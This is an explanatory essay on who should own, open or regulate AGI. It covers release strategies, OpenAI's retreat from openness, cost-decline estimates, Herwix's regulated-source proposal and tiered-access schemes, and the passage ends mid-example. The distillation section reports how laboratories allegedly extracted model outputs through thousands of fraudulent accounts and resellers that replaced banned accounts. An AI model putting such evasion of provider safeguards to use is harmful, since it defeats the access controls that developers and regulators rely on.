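# Public Ownership, Regulated Access and the Spread of AGI

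## What it means to own, open or restrict AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about who should control it. Some predict that the knowledge of how to build AGI will become public whatever its makers want, and that public ownership under regulation is therefore the likely outcome. Others would keep AGI closed, release it in stages, open it to all, or leave it privately owned under public rules.

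Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces an email of May 2015 that contains an early, weaker version of the forecast. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told the entrepreneur Elon Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". Since he expected it to happen anyway, he proposed a project that would recruit many of the top researchers and hold the result through some kind of nonprofit, so that the technology "belongs to the world". Altman thought the development of AI was unstoppable, which is a weaker claim than that the know-how will reach everyone. He also proposed to arrange common ownership rather than predicting that it would come about.

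How soon any of this could happen depends on what counts as AGI. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* uses the term only for systems that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than human workers at any level of expertise. The essay acknowledges that this is a much stricter definition than many people have in mind.

### What can spread, and what can change hands

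People who argue about owning or opening AGI may mean any of six things: the ideas and algorithms behind it, the data that trained it, the model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the compute (chips and electricity), the service that customers use, and the company that runs the service. Economists would ask whether each is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves as much for everyone else, and whether it is non-excludable, meaning that keeping people away from it, once it exists, is impractical or prohibitively costly. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) defines both terms this way. For AI, it also matters whether a holder can take something back after releasing it.

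Ideas and algorithms are non-rival, since any number of engineers can use the same training method at once. A company can keep a method to itself before publication but can't recall it afterwards. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) calls this the "copy problem". Once someone has downloaded a paper, it can keep circulating at almost no cost even if the original host deletes it. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Ideas also spread when an engineer moves to a competitor. The old employer still has the ideas but loses the engineer's time, which is rival.

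Training data is also non-rival, and how well a holder can exclude others depends on the source. Anyone can collect text from the open web, subject to copyright. But in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, the Bank of Italy economist Taboga (2026) counts the conversations and corrections a provider gathers from its users among the assets that a competitor can neither buy nor easily replicate. A leaked dataset is as hard to recall as a leaked method, but it loses value over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites an estimate that text for training language models has an effective half-life of around seven years.

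Model weights are as easy to copy as data, but a copy of the weights provides a finished ability, not just the raw material for one. Weights are large arrays of numbers, often billions of them, and anyone who has them can usually rewrite the software needed to run them, according to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024). Taboga cites Stanford AI Index estimates that the compute to produce the first copy cost about $79 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. Later copies cost almost nothing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* classes weights as non-rival and "excludable until leaked". A developer can keep the weights to itself as long as its security holds, but a single release or theft permanently ends that control. The copies would then be hard to find, because each one can run on relatively little compute.

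A shared resource costs money to maintain even if copying it is cheap. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* that hosting it, documenting it and defending its licence take labour and infrastructure, which are rival (one person's use leaves less for others) even where the file is not.

Compute behaves like an ordinary private good. A chip running one actor's calculation is not available to another at the same time, and whoever possesses the chip can disconnect everyone else. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* rates excludability as high for compute, medium for data and trained models, and low for algorithms. Access to rented compute is also easy to withdraw, because a cloud provider can close a customer's account or expel an intruder it has detected. Chips that a manufacturer has sold and shipped are harder to get back,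 because whoever possesses them controls them.

A running service combines weights with compute and other components. Taboga lists the software that prompts the model and handles its failures, the tools it can call, search systems that feed it current information, servers, and contractual guarantees about uptime and data handling. Downloading the weights provides none of these. A service is rival only when one more user consumes capacity or energy, according to *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026). For example, the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, in July 2026 and soon paused new subscriptions because demand exceeded its server capacity. An operator can cut off one customer or all of them, but it cannot take back the answers its model has already given, and other developers may train their own models on those answers, a technique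 called distillation.

The company is the easiest of the six to transfer. A share has one owner at a time, and a government can buy the shares or take them by law, and later sell them again. The shares carry a right to profits, but *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* notes that ownership may also bring power over the agenda, the ability to exclude others, access to data or political influence, even when it yields no cash. Owning the shares does not bring back anything the company has already released. If a state nationalised a laboratory after it had published a model's weights, the state would acquire the buildings, the chips and the copyright, but not the copies that others had already downloaded.

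### Who knows, who may use, who owns

Who knows how to build an AGI system, who may use it, and who owns it are separate questions, and any answer to one can be combined with any answer to the others.

| Arrangement | Who knows how to build it | Who may use it | Who owns it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private open-weight model | The developer's staff, and outsiders so far as the developer publishes its methods | Anyone with enough compute, within the licence | A company |
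| State-owned secret model | A small cleared staff | Agencies that the state selects | The state |
| Private model under a public licence | The developer's staff, and perhaps inspectors | Customers who meet the regulator's conditions | A company |
| State-owned model, published in full | Anyone with the skill to follow the recipe | Anyone with enough compute | The state |

Who owns an AI model does not determine how much access the public has to it. A company can release its model's weights openly or offer the model only under license. A state can keep a model it owns entirely secret or publish it in full.

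One company can make an AI model that many others are free to use. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone reproduce it and reuse it broadly. Taboga notes that because other firms could also run R1, the cost of renting chips limited what anyone could charge for it, and no single seller could set the price. BLOOM, a 2022 language model, is a partial example of full publication with public support. According to the British policy institute Chatham House, more than 1,000 researchers built it with open code and transparent training data, and trained it on a publicly granted supercomputer. A grant of computer time, however, falls short of public ownership of the model.

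AGI could also have owners other than a company or a single state. Forethought considers a project that several governments sponsor and oversee together, and compares it with a US-only government project, regulated private enterprise, and a global project under the United Nations. Any of these could keep its know-how secret or publish it, and could serve few users or many.

The word "public" makes the three questions harder to keep apart because it can describe knowledge, access or ownership. Scholars of shared resources had to resolve a similar ambiguity. Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that a pasture held in common ends in ruin, but he was describing land where anyone could graze animals. Elinor Ostrom replied in 1990 that most shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems have a bounded group of users who make rules for one another, and that many such arrangements have lasted for centuries.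 Garrido-Merchán applies this distinction to AI, arguing that market, state and commons differ in who holds the right to decide about a resource. How easily people can copy the resource affects how hard an arrangement is to sustain, but does not determine which arrangement it is.

A training method that everyone knows is open to all even if no public body controls it, and a publicly owned laboratory may still keep many secrets. The forecast about AGI therefore needs a further premise, because it moves from a claim about who has the knowledge to a claim about who owns AGI, and adds that its use will be regulated.

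### Open, closed and staged release

A developer with a finished model must decide how outsiders will access it. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own machines. The training data and code may stay private, and the licence may still restrict how people use the model, as Meta's did when it released Llama in 2023.

Open source is a stricter standard. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the term's definition for software, published a definition for AI in 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system, and that they receive enough to build a substantially similar one. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* lists the training datasets, the code and the model's parameters among the required parts, but the definition itself accepts detailed information about the data in place of the datasets. Someone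 with only open weights can run today's model but must still work out much of how to build the next one, whereas an open-source release supplies most of that knowledge. Many models that their makers call open source are open-weight only. The chipmaker NVIDIA has gone further with some of its Nemotron models, publishing training data and methods along with the weights.

In a closed release, the developer keeps the model's weights private and lets people query the model through a chat window or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. The developer can monitor use, refuse customers, and change or withdraw the model.

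In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps, from a few trusted users to the public, while checking for risks. OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 this way in 2019. The final step may be open weights or a closed service, so the decision to stage a release sets its timing but not how much access the public eventually gets.

In each of these, the developer decides who may hold or use a system and on what terms. Regulated access gives that decision to a public or publicly accountable body. One variant, regulated source, would require approved organisations to share code and know-how with one another.

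### How OpenAI went from open to closed

Much of the present dispute began with OpenAI, which introduced itself in December 2015 as a non-profit that would build value for everyone rather than for shareholders. It promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and said it would share any patents with the world. Fortune (2015) reported the founders' worry that commercial interests guided companies' AI research, even though companies often shared that research in papers.

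The founders' private view of openness was narrower. In a 2016 email, Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, wrote that it would "make sense to start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science. VentureBeat quotes more of the email, in which he added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term because it helped with recruitment. Musk, a co-founder, approved the idea, according to Fortune (2024).

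OpenAI says its research led it to conclude in early 2017 that the compute for AGI would cost billions of dollars. That July, Sutskever thought the hardware might cost less than $10 billion. Such a high cost affects openness as well as fundraising, because investors who pay that much for a first copy will usually want something they can sell.

After GPT-2, OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-3 and GPT-4, and Chatham House complained in 2024 that the company no longer supplied even basic documentation of these systems. OpenAI had already conceded in February 2023 that "we were wrong in our original thinking about openness" and said that it now aimed to share access safely. Critics suspected that such changes were meant as much to protect market value as to improve safety. The 2016 email shows that the intention to share less came before OpenAI had a commercial product to protect, but it does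 not show which motive mattered more later.

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, calling it a "closed-source de facto subsidiary" of its largest backer, Microsoft. OpenAI replied that Musk had understood that its mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI, and pointed to the free version of its product that hundreds of millions of people use. Musk's complaint was largely about who owns the technology and who knows how it works, while OpenAI's defence was largely about who may use it.

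OpenAI has since partly returned to open releases. After DeepSeek R1 came out, OpenAI published GPT-OSS, a family of open-weight models that can run on modest hardware, including consumer graphics chips, while continuing to sell its leading models as a closed service.

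## The case that AGI know-how will spread

OpenAI could stop publishing its methods, but it could not stop other laboratories from working them out. People who expect the know-how for AGI to become public think every developer is in this position, and that secrecy only buys time. Their argument has four premises:

1. Ideas leak. When a method works in one laboratory, others hear of it or find it for themselves.
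2. The cost of reproducing any given capability falls from year to year.
3. Many companies, governments and individuals want the capability.
4. No one can hold all of them back for ever.

If all four are true, many others will eventually be able to build whatever one developer can build today. As costs fall, more developers can afford to try, and once enough of them can, at least one will try.

The argument depends heavily on the words "eventually" and "for ever". If there is a 10% chance each year that some outsider reproduces a secret system, the chance that the secret lasts 20 years is about 12% (0.9^20), and the chance that it lasts 50 years is about 0.5%. So the conclusion can follow even if the secret is hard to crack. It could fail if the yearly chance shrank quickly towards zero, for instance because the first developer of AGI used it to stop everyone else, or because governments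 tightened their controls faster than costs fell. The fourth premise is therefore partly a prediction about politics, and probably the easiest of the four to doubt.

### How know-how gets out

For years, developers published what they found. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) treats OpenAI's growing secrecy as an example of a wider change. Frontier developers now have a commercial reason to keep their advances to themselves, and they also worry about misuse. They have more control over publication than over any other way their know-how spreads.

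Staff who change employer are harder to control. Pilz and colleagues think that efficiency improvements now spread mainly this way because less research is published, though they offer this as an observation, without data. An engineer who leaves can pass on things that papers tend to omit, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a training run going across thousands of chips. The former employer can sue over copied files, but the engineer will still remember what they learned there.

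Rivals may also find the same method independently. Knowing that something is possible makes it less risky to spend money looking for it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) offers some indirect evidence. It combined results from 38 tests to place 179 AI models on a single scale of capability. The ten best models, which included some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of one another, or roughly four months of progress at the frontier's pace of about 0.55 units a year. Competitors that guard their methods could hardly stay so close unless they were making similar discoveries or learning of each other's, though the scores don't show which.

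An open-weight release lets people use a model without paying to train it, though they may still not know how it was trained. Only one developer has to release its weights, even if every other company with the same capability keeps its own private. How long it usually takes for one to do so can be measured.

Someone who steals a model gets the same file, possibly without the developer's knowledge. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as the likely thieves. But a stolen model need not become public. A government that stole the weights of an AGI system would have good reasons to keep them to itself, and there might then be only two holders for a long time.

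### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation, in which a "student" model learns from the answers of a stronger "teacher", is the channel developers complained about most in 2026. The student's developer can also use the teacher to write practice tasks or grade the student's work.

Laboratories routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Liu (2026) points out in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* that most of the leading companies that sell closed models forbid outsiders to do the same. The US company Anthropic does not offer its Claude models commercially in China. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), it alleged that three Chinese laboratories had nevertheless conducted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI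 and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic said the laboratories bought access from resellers, who spread the traffic over large networks of accounts and replaced each account that Anthropic banned. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' prompts with ordinary customers' requests. The prompts focused on coding, the use of software tools and multi-step reasoning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

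*America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in June Anthropic accused the Chinese company Alibaba of the "largest known distillation attack" on its models. In September three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA, released a joint advisory about such campaigns. It named six Chinese companies, including all four that Anthropic had accused, and alleged that they had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). The agencies said these campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, CyberScoop reports. At the end of that month OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation too, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry,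 2026).

All of these accusers are either business competitors of the accused or agencies of a rival government. Anthropic also uses its findings to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. That article covers later allegations, for which nobody had published server logs or training data. Anthropic's account is detailed enough to make large-scale copying seem likely, but it is much less clear how much the copying contributed to the Chinese models. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges are under 1% of the total Anthropic reported, and it would be surprising if they explained most of DeepSeek's progress, even if they were well chosen.

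Distillation also has limits as a way to spread know-how. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents found that distillation had moved from research into mainstream industrial use. But *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals as chip curbs bite*, the Straits Times article that carried the review, adds that distillation cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. Developers who use it can transfer some of a leading model's skills to their own model, but they learn only part of how to train a leading model themselves. They also depend on the leading model being sold, because they could not query a system that its developer used only in-house.

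Even so, these campaigns are evidence for the third premise, since companies don't run thousands of fake accounts to get something they don't much want. They may also illustrate the fourth. Anthropic reported that new safeguards had cut distillers' data collection by about 90% to 99%. Anonymous sources then claimed that the Chinese laboratories had turned to OpenAI, whose defences they considered looser, though IBTimes UK stresses that this is unverified. If the claim is true, Anthropic's safeguards mainly moved the problem to OpenAI.

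### The price of an old capability

The second premise is the easiest to quantify. Training a model to a given capability gets cheaper because chips deliver more computing per dollar and better algorithms need less computing. Pilz and colleagues cite the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy, which fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Better algorithms account for much of this kind of fall. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, a landmark image classifier of 2012, had dropped 44-fold by 2019.

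Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made a similar estimate for language models, using over 200 test results from 2012 to 2023. A language model predicts text more accurately if it has more parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and is trained on more text. The researchers assumed that better algorithms make each parameter and each piece of text more effective every year, and estimated the rate of improvement that fit the results. They found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, which means it fell by a factor of roughly three each year. The estimate covers only the initial training on text, so it leaves out later improvements such as prompting a model to reason step by step.

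The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues, a collaboration between the research institute Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, arrived at about 6 times a year by a different method. It models capability as

C = k log F + b

where F is the compute used in training, k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, the researchers compared smaller and larger models within the same family, because these share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. This gave an average k of 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by about 0.297 a year. The yearly saving in compute is therefore exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

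Only three families, all versions of Meta's Llama, had enough data for this. Llama 2 implied a saving of about 4 times a year and Llama 3.1 about 20 times. The researchers were more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to drop it, and their full range is 1 to 50 times a year.

The table applies these rates to a training run that costs $1 billion today, dividing the cost by the rate once for each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) adds an improvement of about 1.3 times a year in the computing that a dollar buys, which the table includes in separate rows.

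| Yearly fall in cost | After one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times (algorithms) | $333 million | $37 million | $4.1 million |
| 3.9 times (with cheaper hardware) | $256 million | $17 million | $1.1 million |
| 6 times (algorithms) | $167 million | $4.6 million | $130,000 |
| 7.8 times (with cheaper hardware) | $128 million | $2.1 million | $35,000 |

Thousands of companies and many universities could afford the run at $4.1 million, and a small start-up could afford it at $130,000. But these figures cover only the final training run, not salaries, data, failed experiments or the cost of obtaining the recipe. The rates also apply only to someone who has the improved algorithms.

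Compounding also magnifies any error in the rate. After five years, the cost would be about $51 million if it halved every 14 months, the slow end of the 2024 estimate, and about $240,000 if it halved every five months. The wider range of 1 to 50 times a year is too broad for a five-year forecast, since the resulting cost could be anywhere from $1 billion to about $3. The company Mosaic provides a rough check. It claimed in 2022 to have matched GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, for a tenth of the price. That is a fall of a little over 3 times a year, including hardware gains, which suggests that the upper rows are the safer guide, although this is a single case and the company's own claim.

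The smooth rates may also mislead, because progress may come in uneven jumps. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale, at 2023 levels of compute) to a single change, from an older design called the LSTM to the Transformer, which underlies today's language models. Most of the rest came from a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text. A follower who waits five years might therefore benefit from another change that large, or only from small refinements.

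The same study found that the gains from better algorithms depend on scale. For tiny training runs of about 10^16 operations, the total gain could be as little as 20-fold, less than the improvement from hardware. This limits hobbyists more than mid-sized companies. GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations, so a run costing a few million dollars is far above the scale where the gains were smallest. But if algorithms save less at smaller scales, estimates based on frontier training runs will tend to exaggerate how cheap a capability eventually becomes.

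### The leaders move too

Pilz and colleagues accept that capabilities spread as costs fall, but their analysis also contains the main objection to reading too much into this. They write a model's performance as

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where i is the money a developer invests in compute, f_h converts money into computing operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both functions improve over time. The improvement lets a developer reach a given performance for less money, which they call the access effect. It also lets a developer who spends the same money reach a higher performance, which they call the performance effect. Everyone gets both, including the richest laboratories.

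They illustrate this with three developers: a large investor, a company with a moderate budget, and an individual. At first none of them can build a system with Capability X. Efficiency then improves enough for the large investor to build one. After another improvement the company can too, and eventually so can the individual. By then the large investor has already built something better without raising its budget.

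In practice, large investors do raise their budgets. GPT-4 reportedly cost more than ten times as much to train as GPT-3 had three years earlier. On the capability scale of Ho and colleagues, better algorithms alone would raise the capability of a laboratory with constant compute by around 0.3 units a year, while the frontier has been rising by about 0.55. The laboratory would therefore fall about 0.25 units further behind each year, even if it learned every new method as soon as the leaders did. In a little over two years, the gap would grow by the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The figure of 0.3 could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, so the gap might widen much faster or hardly at all. Distillation and open-weight releases would narrow it, while the leaders' secrecy about their algorithms would widen it.

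The lead matters less if performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and better ones have offered little extra benefit since. Followers can catch up completely in such a field, unless the leader has used its early start to lock in customers. It is unclear where a ceiling would be for AGI. A system that does a company's accounts as well as the best accountant may be close to one. But in trading, litigation or war, the aim is to beat an opponent, and Pilz and colleagues expect even a small advantage in such contests to bring outsized rewards.

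### Which systems spread, and when

None of this refutes the four premises. If they hold, any fixed capability eventually spreads. AGI in the ordinary sense is a fixed capability, that of matching people across most intellectual work, so the know-how to build it would in time become common. But the level of the most capable systems keeps rising, and the premises are compatible with a few organisations always owning those systems.

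The timing depends on both the cost of the first AGI and the rate of progress. If training costs fall by a factor of 3 each year, a $1 billion run would cost $1 million in a little over six years. If they fall by a factor of 6, it would take just under four years. If the first AGI took a $100 billion run, reaching $1 million would take about ten and a half years at the slower rate and six and a half at the faster one. These estimates assume that followers get the improved methods promptly, so successful secrecy would lengthen them. An open-weight release could make them irrelevant for anyone who wants to use AGI and doesn't need to know how to build it.

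Who gains AGI know-how depends on how it spreads. An engineer who changes jobs brings it to one competitor, and a spy brings it to one government. Only publication and open release reach everybody at once, and both require someone who has the knowledge or the weights to decide to share them. A method could therefore spread from one laboratory to twenty without becoming public, if all twenty kept it secret. It would become public only if at least one of them published it, or if costs fell so far that outsiders could work it out for themselves.

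## The case for regulated sharing among approved organisations

Know-how could also reach a limited group of laboratories through deliberate government policy. Alex Herwix proposed one such arrangement, called regulated source, in 2023. A publicly accountable regulator would set standards for organisations that want to build or use advanced AI. Only those that met the standards would take part, and they would have to share their know-how with each other.

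Herwix wanted to avoid two dangers. If AI is open source, careless or malicious people can obtain a dangerous system and may cause a catastrophe. If it is closed source, the few companies or governments that control it may use it to dominate everyone else. He thought people too often treated open and closed source as the only options. Others also sought a middle way. According to the policy institute CEPA, Sam Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that regulation should apply above a capability threshold, and suggested that the law should not permit open source above it. Unlike Herwix, who would distinguish between organisations, Altman would distinguish between models by their capability.

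Regulated source makes most sense to someone who takes both dangers seriously and thinks a regulator can admit roughly the right number of members. Too many members would make leaks and accidents likely, while too few could still dominate everyone else, especially if they worked together. A badly designed scheme might have both problems. Herwix doesn't say how many members he has in mind.

### How regulated source would work

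Herwix leaves open whether the regulator would be a government agency, an intergovernmental organisation or a recognised professional body. When critics questioned the regulator's power, he suggested including representatives from government, civil society and universities who would check one another. He also suggested public scrutiny and the ability to sue in international courts. He does not say who would appoint the representatives or how they would settle disagreements.

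The regulator would publish standards covering what organisations use AI for and how they conduct themselves. Any organisation that met them would be eligible to join. Members could still charge for subscriptions, licences or support, but they would have a duty to serve the public benefit.

Herwix is less clear about what members would have to share. He mentions code and other knowledge connected with the approved uses of AI, but does not say whether this includes model weights. One of his replies about security suggests that it might. This matters because a member that received only code and methods would still need data, staff and compute to train a model.

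Sharing is supposed to weaken the race between laboratories by making a lead less valuable. Suppose a new training method earns a laboratory $100 million for every month that no competitor has it, and competitors normally take six months to catch up. The laboratory would gain $600 million from being first, which is a strong reason to hurry and perhaps to skip some safety tests. If it had to share the method after one month, it would gain only $100 million.

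But the sharing rule also weakens the incentive to do the research. If the method cost $300 million to develop, the laboratory would make a profit without the rule and a loss with it. Herwix is fairly relaxed about this, since he wants to remove much of the financial incentive anyway and would be happy for the field to attract organisations with other motives. Someone would still have to pay for the training runs, though. Other members could pay licence fees, which his proposal allows, or governments could fund the work, but he doesn't work out either option.

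A laboratory might also hide its best methods. The regulator's inspectors would need enough expertise to notice when a member's models had improved by more than its disclosures could explain. And the rule would slow the race only among members, who would still have a reason to hurry if they feared a competitor outside the scheme.

Herwix's closest real example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, which inspects nuclear facilities and helps countries use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes. He acknowledges that, as far as he knows, the agency cannot make the owners of privately developed nuclear technology share it. The comparison therefore supports a body that combines inspection with technical help, but not compulsory sharing, the most distinctive part of his proposal.

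### Would it centralise power or amount to nationalization?

One critic argued that regulated source is more centralised than closed source. Today anyone can write AI software and decide who else may have it, but under Herwix's scheme they would need the regulator's permission. Herwix replied that every approved organisation would have access to what the others knew, so capabilities would spread more widely among competent developers than they do now. He accepted that this would fail if the entry requirements suited only a few large companies, and wanted the regulator to invest in new members and remove members that no longer met the standard.

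This reply partly answers the critic. Knowledge might well spread to more organisations, but a single body would decide which ones, and the critic was worried about that decision. A company that dislikes OpenAI's terms can try to build its own model, but a company the regulator rejected would have no lawful alternative.

Other critics said the proposal was effectively nationalization. They argued that government departments can also compete with one another, and that without the profit motive only governments and non-profits would want to take part. Some added that governments had handled catastrophic risks badly, citing COVID, and that Google DeepMind was far more competent in AI than any government. Herwix answered that the regulator need not be a government body, that it could allow different amounts of profit for different uses, and that laboratories such as DeepMind would still do the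 technical work.

Regulated source would not be nationalization, which transfers a company or its assets to a state, because shareholders would keep their shares. But a regulator that decided who may work in the industry, how much profit they may make and which secrets they must give away would have many of an owner's powers. Investors might not care much about the distinction if exclusive know-how was most of what they had paid for.

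One of the critics also argued that companies could end the race themselves by joining whichever laboratory was ahead, as OpenAI had offered to do late in the race. Herwix replied that if cooperation is desirable, it would be better to settle the terms in advance than to trust a company to cooperate when it chooses. I think he is right about the timing, but his argument does not show that a regulator would choose better terms.

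### Would the code leak?

Another critic expected regulated source to become open source in practice, because someone would leak the code as someone had leaked Meta's Llama. Llama is a relevant comparison because Meta had at first given its weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. Herwix replied that Llama spread because everyone wanted it and nobody had much reason to hold it back, whereas a regulated industry could have stricter security and penalties for unauthorised use. He also pointed out that organisations already protect the private keys that secure their data, and that closed laboratories can suffer leaks too.

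This is his weakest reply. A computer can use a private key without anyone reading it, but engineers have to read code to learn from it. Closed laboratories can also leak, but the risk grows with the number of organisations that hold the secret. Suppose each has a 2% chance of leaking it in any year. A single laboratory would have about an 82% chance of keeping the secret for ten years, while twenty organisations with independent risks would have less than a 2% chance. For the secret to be equally safe, each of the twenty would need to cut its annual risk to about 0.1%.

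Herwix could limit the damage from leaks by leaving weights out of the sharing rule. Outsiders who obtained leaked code would still have to train a model, which only those with large budgets could afford until costs fell.

### Could a regulator make anyone share?

The last main objection was that the IAEA never achieved anything like this. The critic said that countries that could build nuclear weapons built them, and that those that accepted inspections agreed to much less than full sharing. Herwix said he was not optimistic about a worldwide agency either. But AI companies are not sovereign states, and he thought the US, the UK and the EU could force their own companies to cooperate. A company that moved to the Bahamas to escape would struggle to get enough compute and would lose its largest markets.

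Events in 2026 support him on how much power governments have over companies. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reports that in June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its frontier models, and that Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models for all users. OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. But neither company had to share its methods with a competitor, which would be a much bigger demand. The reply also does little to address rivalry between states, since the US could compel OpenAI but not DeepSeek.

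The same events are less encouraging about public accountability. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), the governance consultant Michelle De Mooy accepts that governments may reasonably review powerful models before release, but objects that the US process had no published criteria or defined timelines. The government also had not explained how it selected the organisations with access. Altman complained that he did not like "the government picking the customers". A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), which carries a CNBC report based on two anonymous sources.

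Herwix's published standards and right to sue are meant to prevent this kind of secrecy, but a government under pressure might still prefer to keep its discretion. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that the June restrictions punished allies indiscriminately. It recommends arranging in advance for trusted defenders, such as allied cybersecurity agencies, to keep their access when a government restricts everyone else's.

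### Matching access to risk

Most of the related proposals from 2026 are less ambitious than regulated source, which is mainly about who knows how to build AI. They propose tiered access, in which a user's level of access to a model depends on who the user is and how dangerous the model is. The developer would not have to teach competitors how to build it.

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose three tiers of access, which regulating bodies such as national AI safety institutes would administer. Tier 1 systems are for learning, and anyone could use them without giving their name. Tier 2 is for research and development, with identity checks that would become stricter as the systems became more capable. Only vetted organisations could use the frontier systems in Tier 3, and the operator would record what they did and could revoke their access.

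Toh and Jain assign a system to a tier with the rule

T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

where the four scores, each from 1 to 3, cover its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure or misuse in its field, and its intended use and demonstrated safety. A small model that cannot act on its own might score 1 for autonomy, but if it could help to design viruses it might score 3 for consequences and would belong in Tier 3. Taking the maximum prevents a developer from offsetting a dangerous feature with several harmless ones. It also means that one mistaken score can put a harmless system out of most people's reach, and Toh and Jain admit that the science of evaluating AI is still young.

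They also admit that weights leak, that some developers will publish theirs anyway, and that restricting frontier systems concentrates capability in fewer hands. Their scheme therefore has a milder form of both problems that Herwix set out to solve.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sets out a more detailed scheme for AI tools trained on biological data. Carter and Butchello wrote it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, after interviewing developers, funders and biosecurity experts. The scheme sets separate conditions for people who want the full model and people who only want to query it through an API.

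| Risk level | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4 (high) | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

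API access has looser conditions because the host can still look for unusual patterns of queries, whereas someone with the full model can remove its safeguards. An API also helps researchers who lack the computers or expertise to run the model themselves, so it may be more useful to them than a free download.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) makes a similar suggestion for general-purpose models. When a model is too risky to release openly but has clear scientific value, its developer could let only credentialed researchers download it, much as the biomedical databases dbGaP and UK Biobank restrict access to their data.

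Under Carter and Butchello's tiered access, licences at levels 3 and 4 would forbid recipients from passing the model on, while Herwix's regulated source would oblige members to share with other members. CEPI, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, is planning a platform that combines elements of both. Data providers, tool developers, researchers and vaccine manufacturers would use it to pool resources, and access to each resource would depend on how easily someone could misuse it. Their common goal of preparing for pandemics probably makes sharing easier than it would be between commercial competitors.

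Many of the systems needed for tiered access do not exist yet. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of whether AI models refuse dangerous biology requests, recommends giving verified scientists some material that models should withhold from the public. It notes that nobody has systematically deployed the necessary identity checks for AI biosecurity. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also finds no binding system for verifying who has access to models.

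### A university laboratory under both designs

Suppose a university laboratory studies how influenza evolves to escape vaccines, and wants to use a model that predicts the effects of mutations. The developer trained the model on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and checked its predictions in new experiments. Carter and Butchello's example of level 4 is a model much like this.

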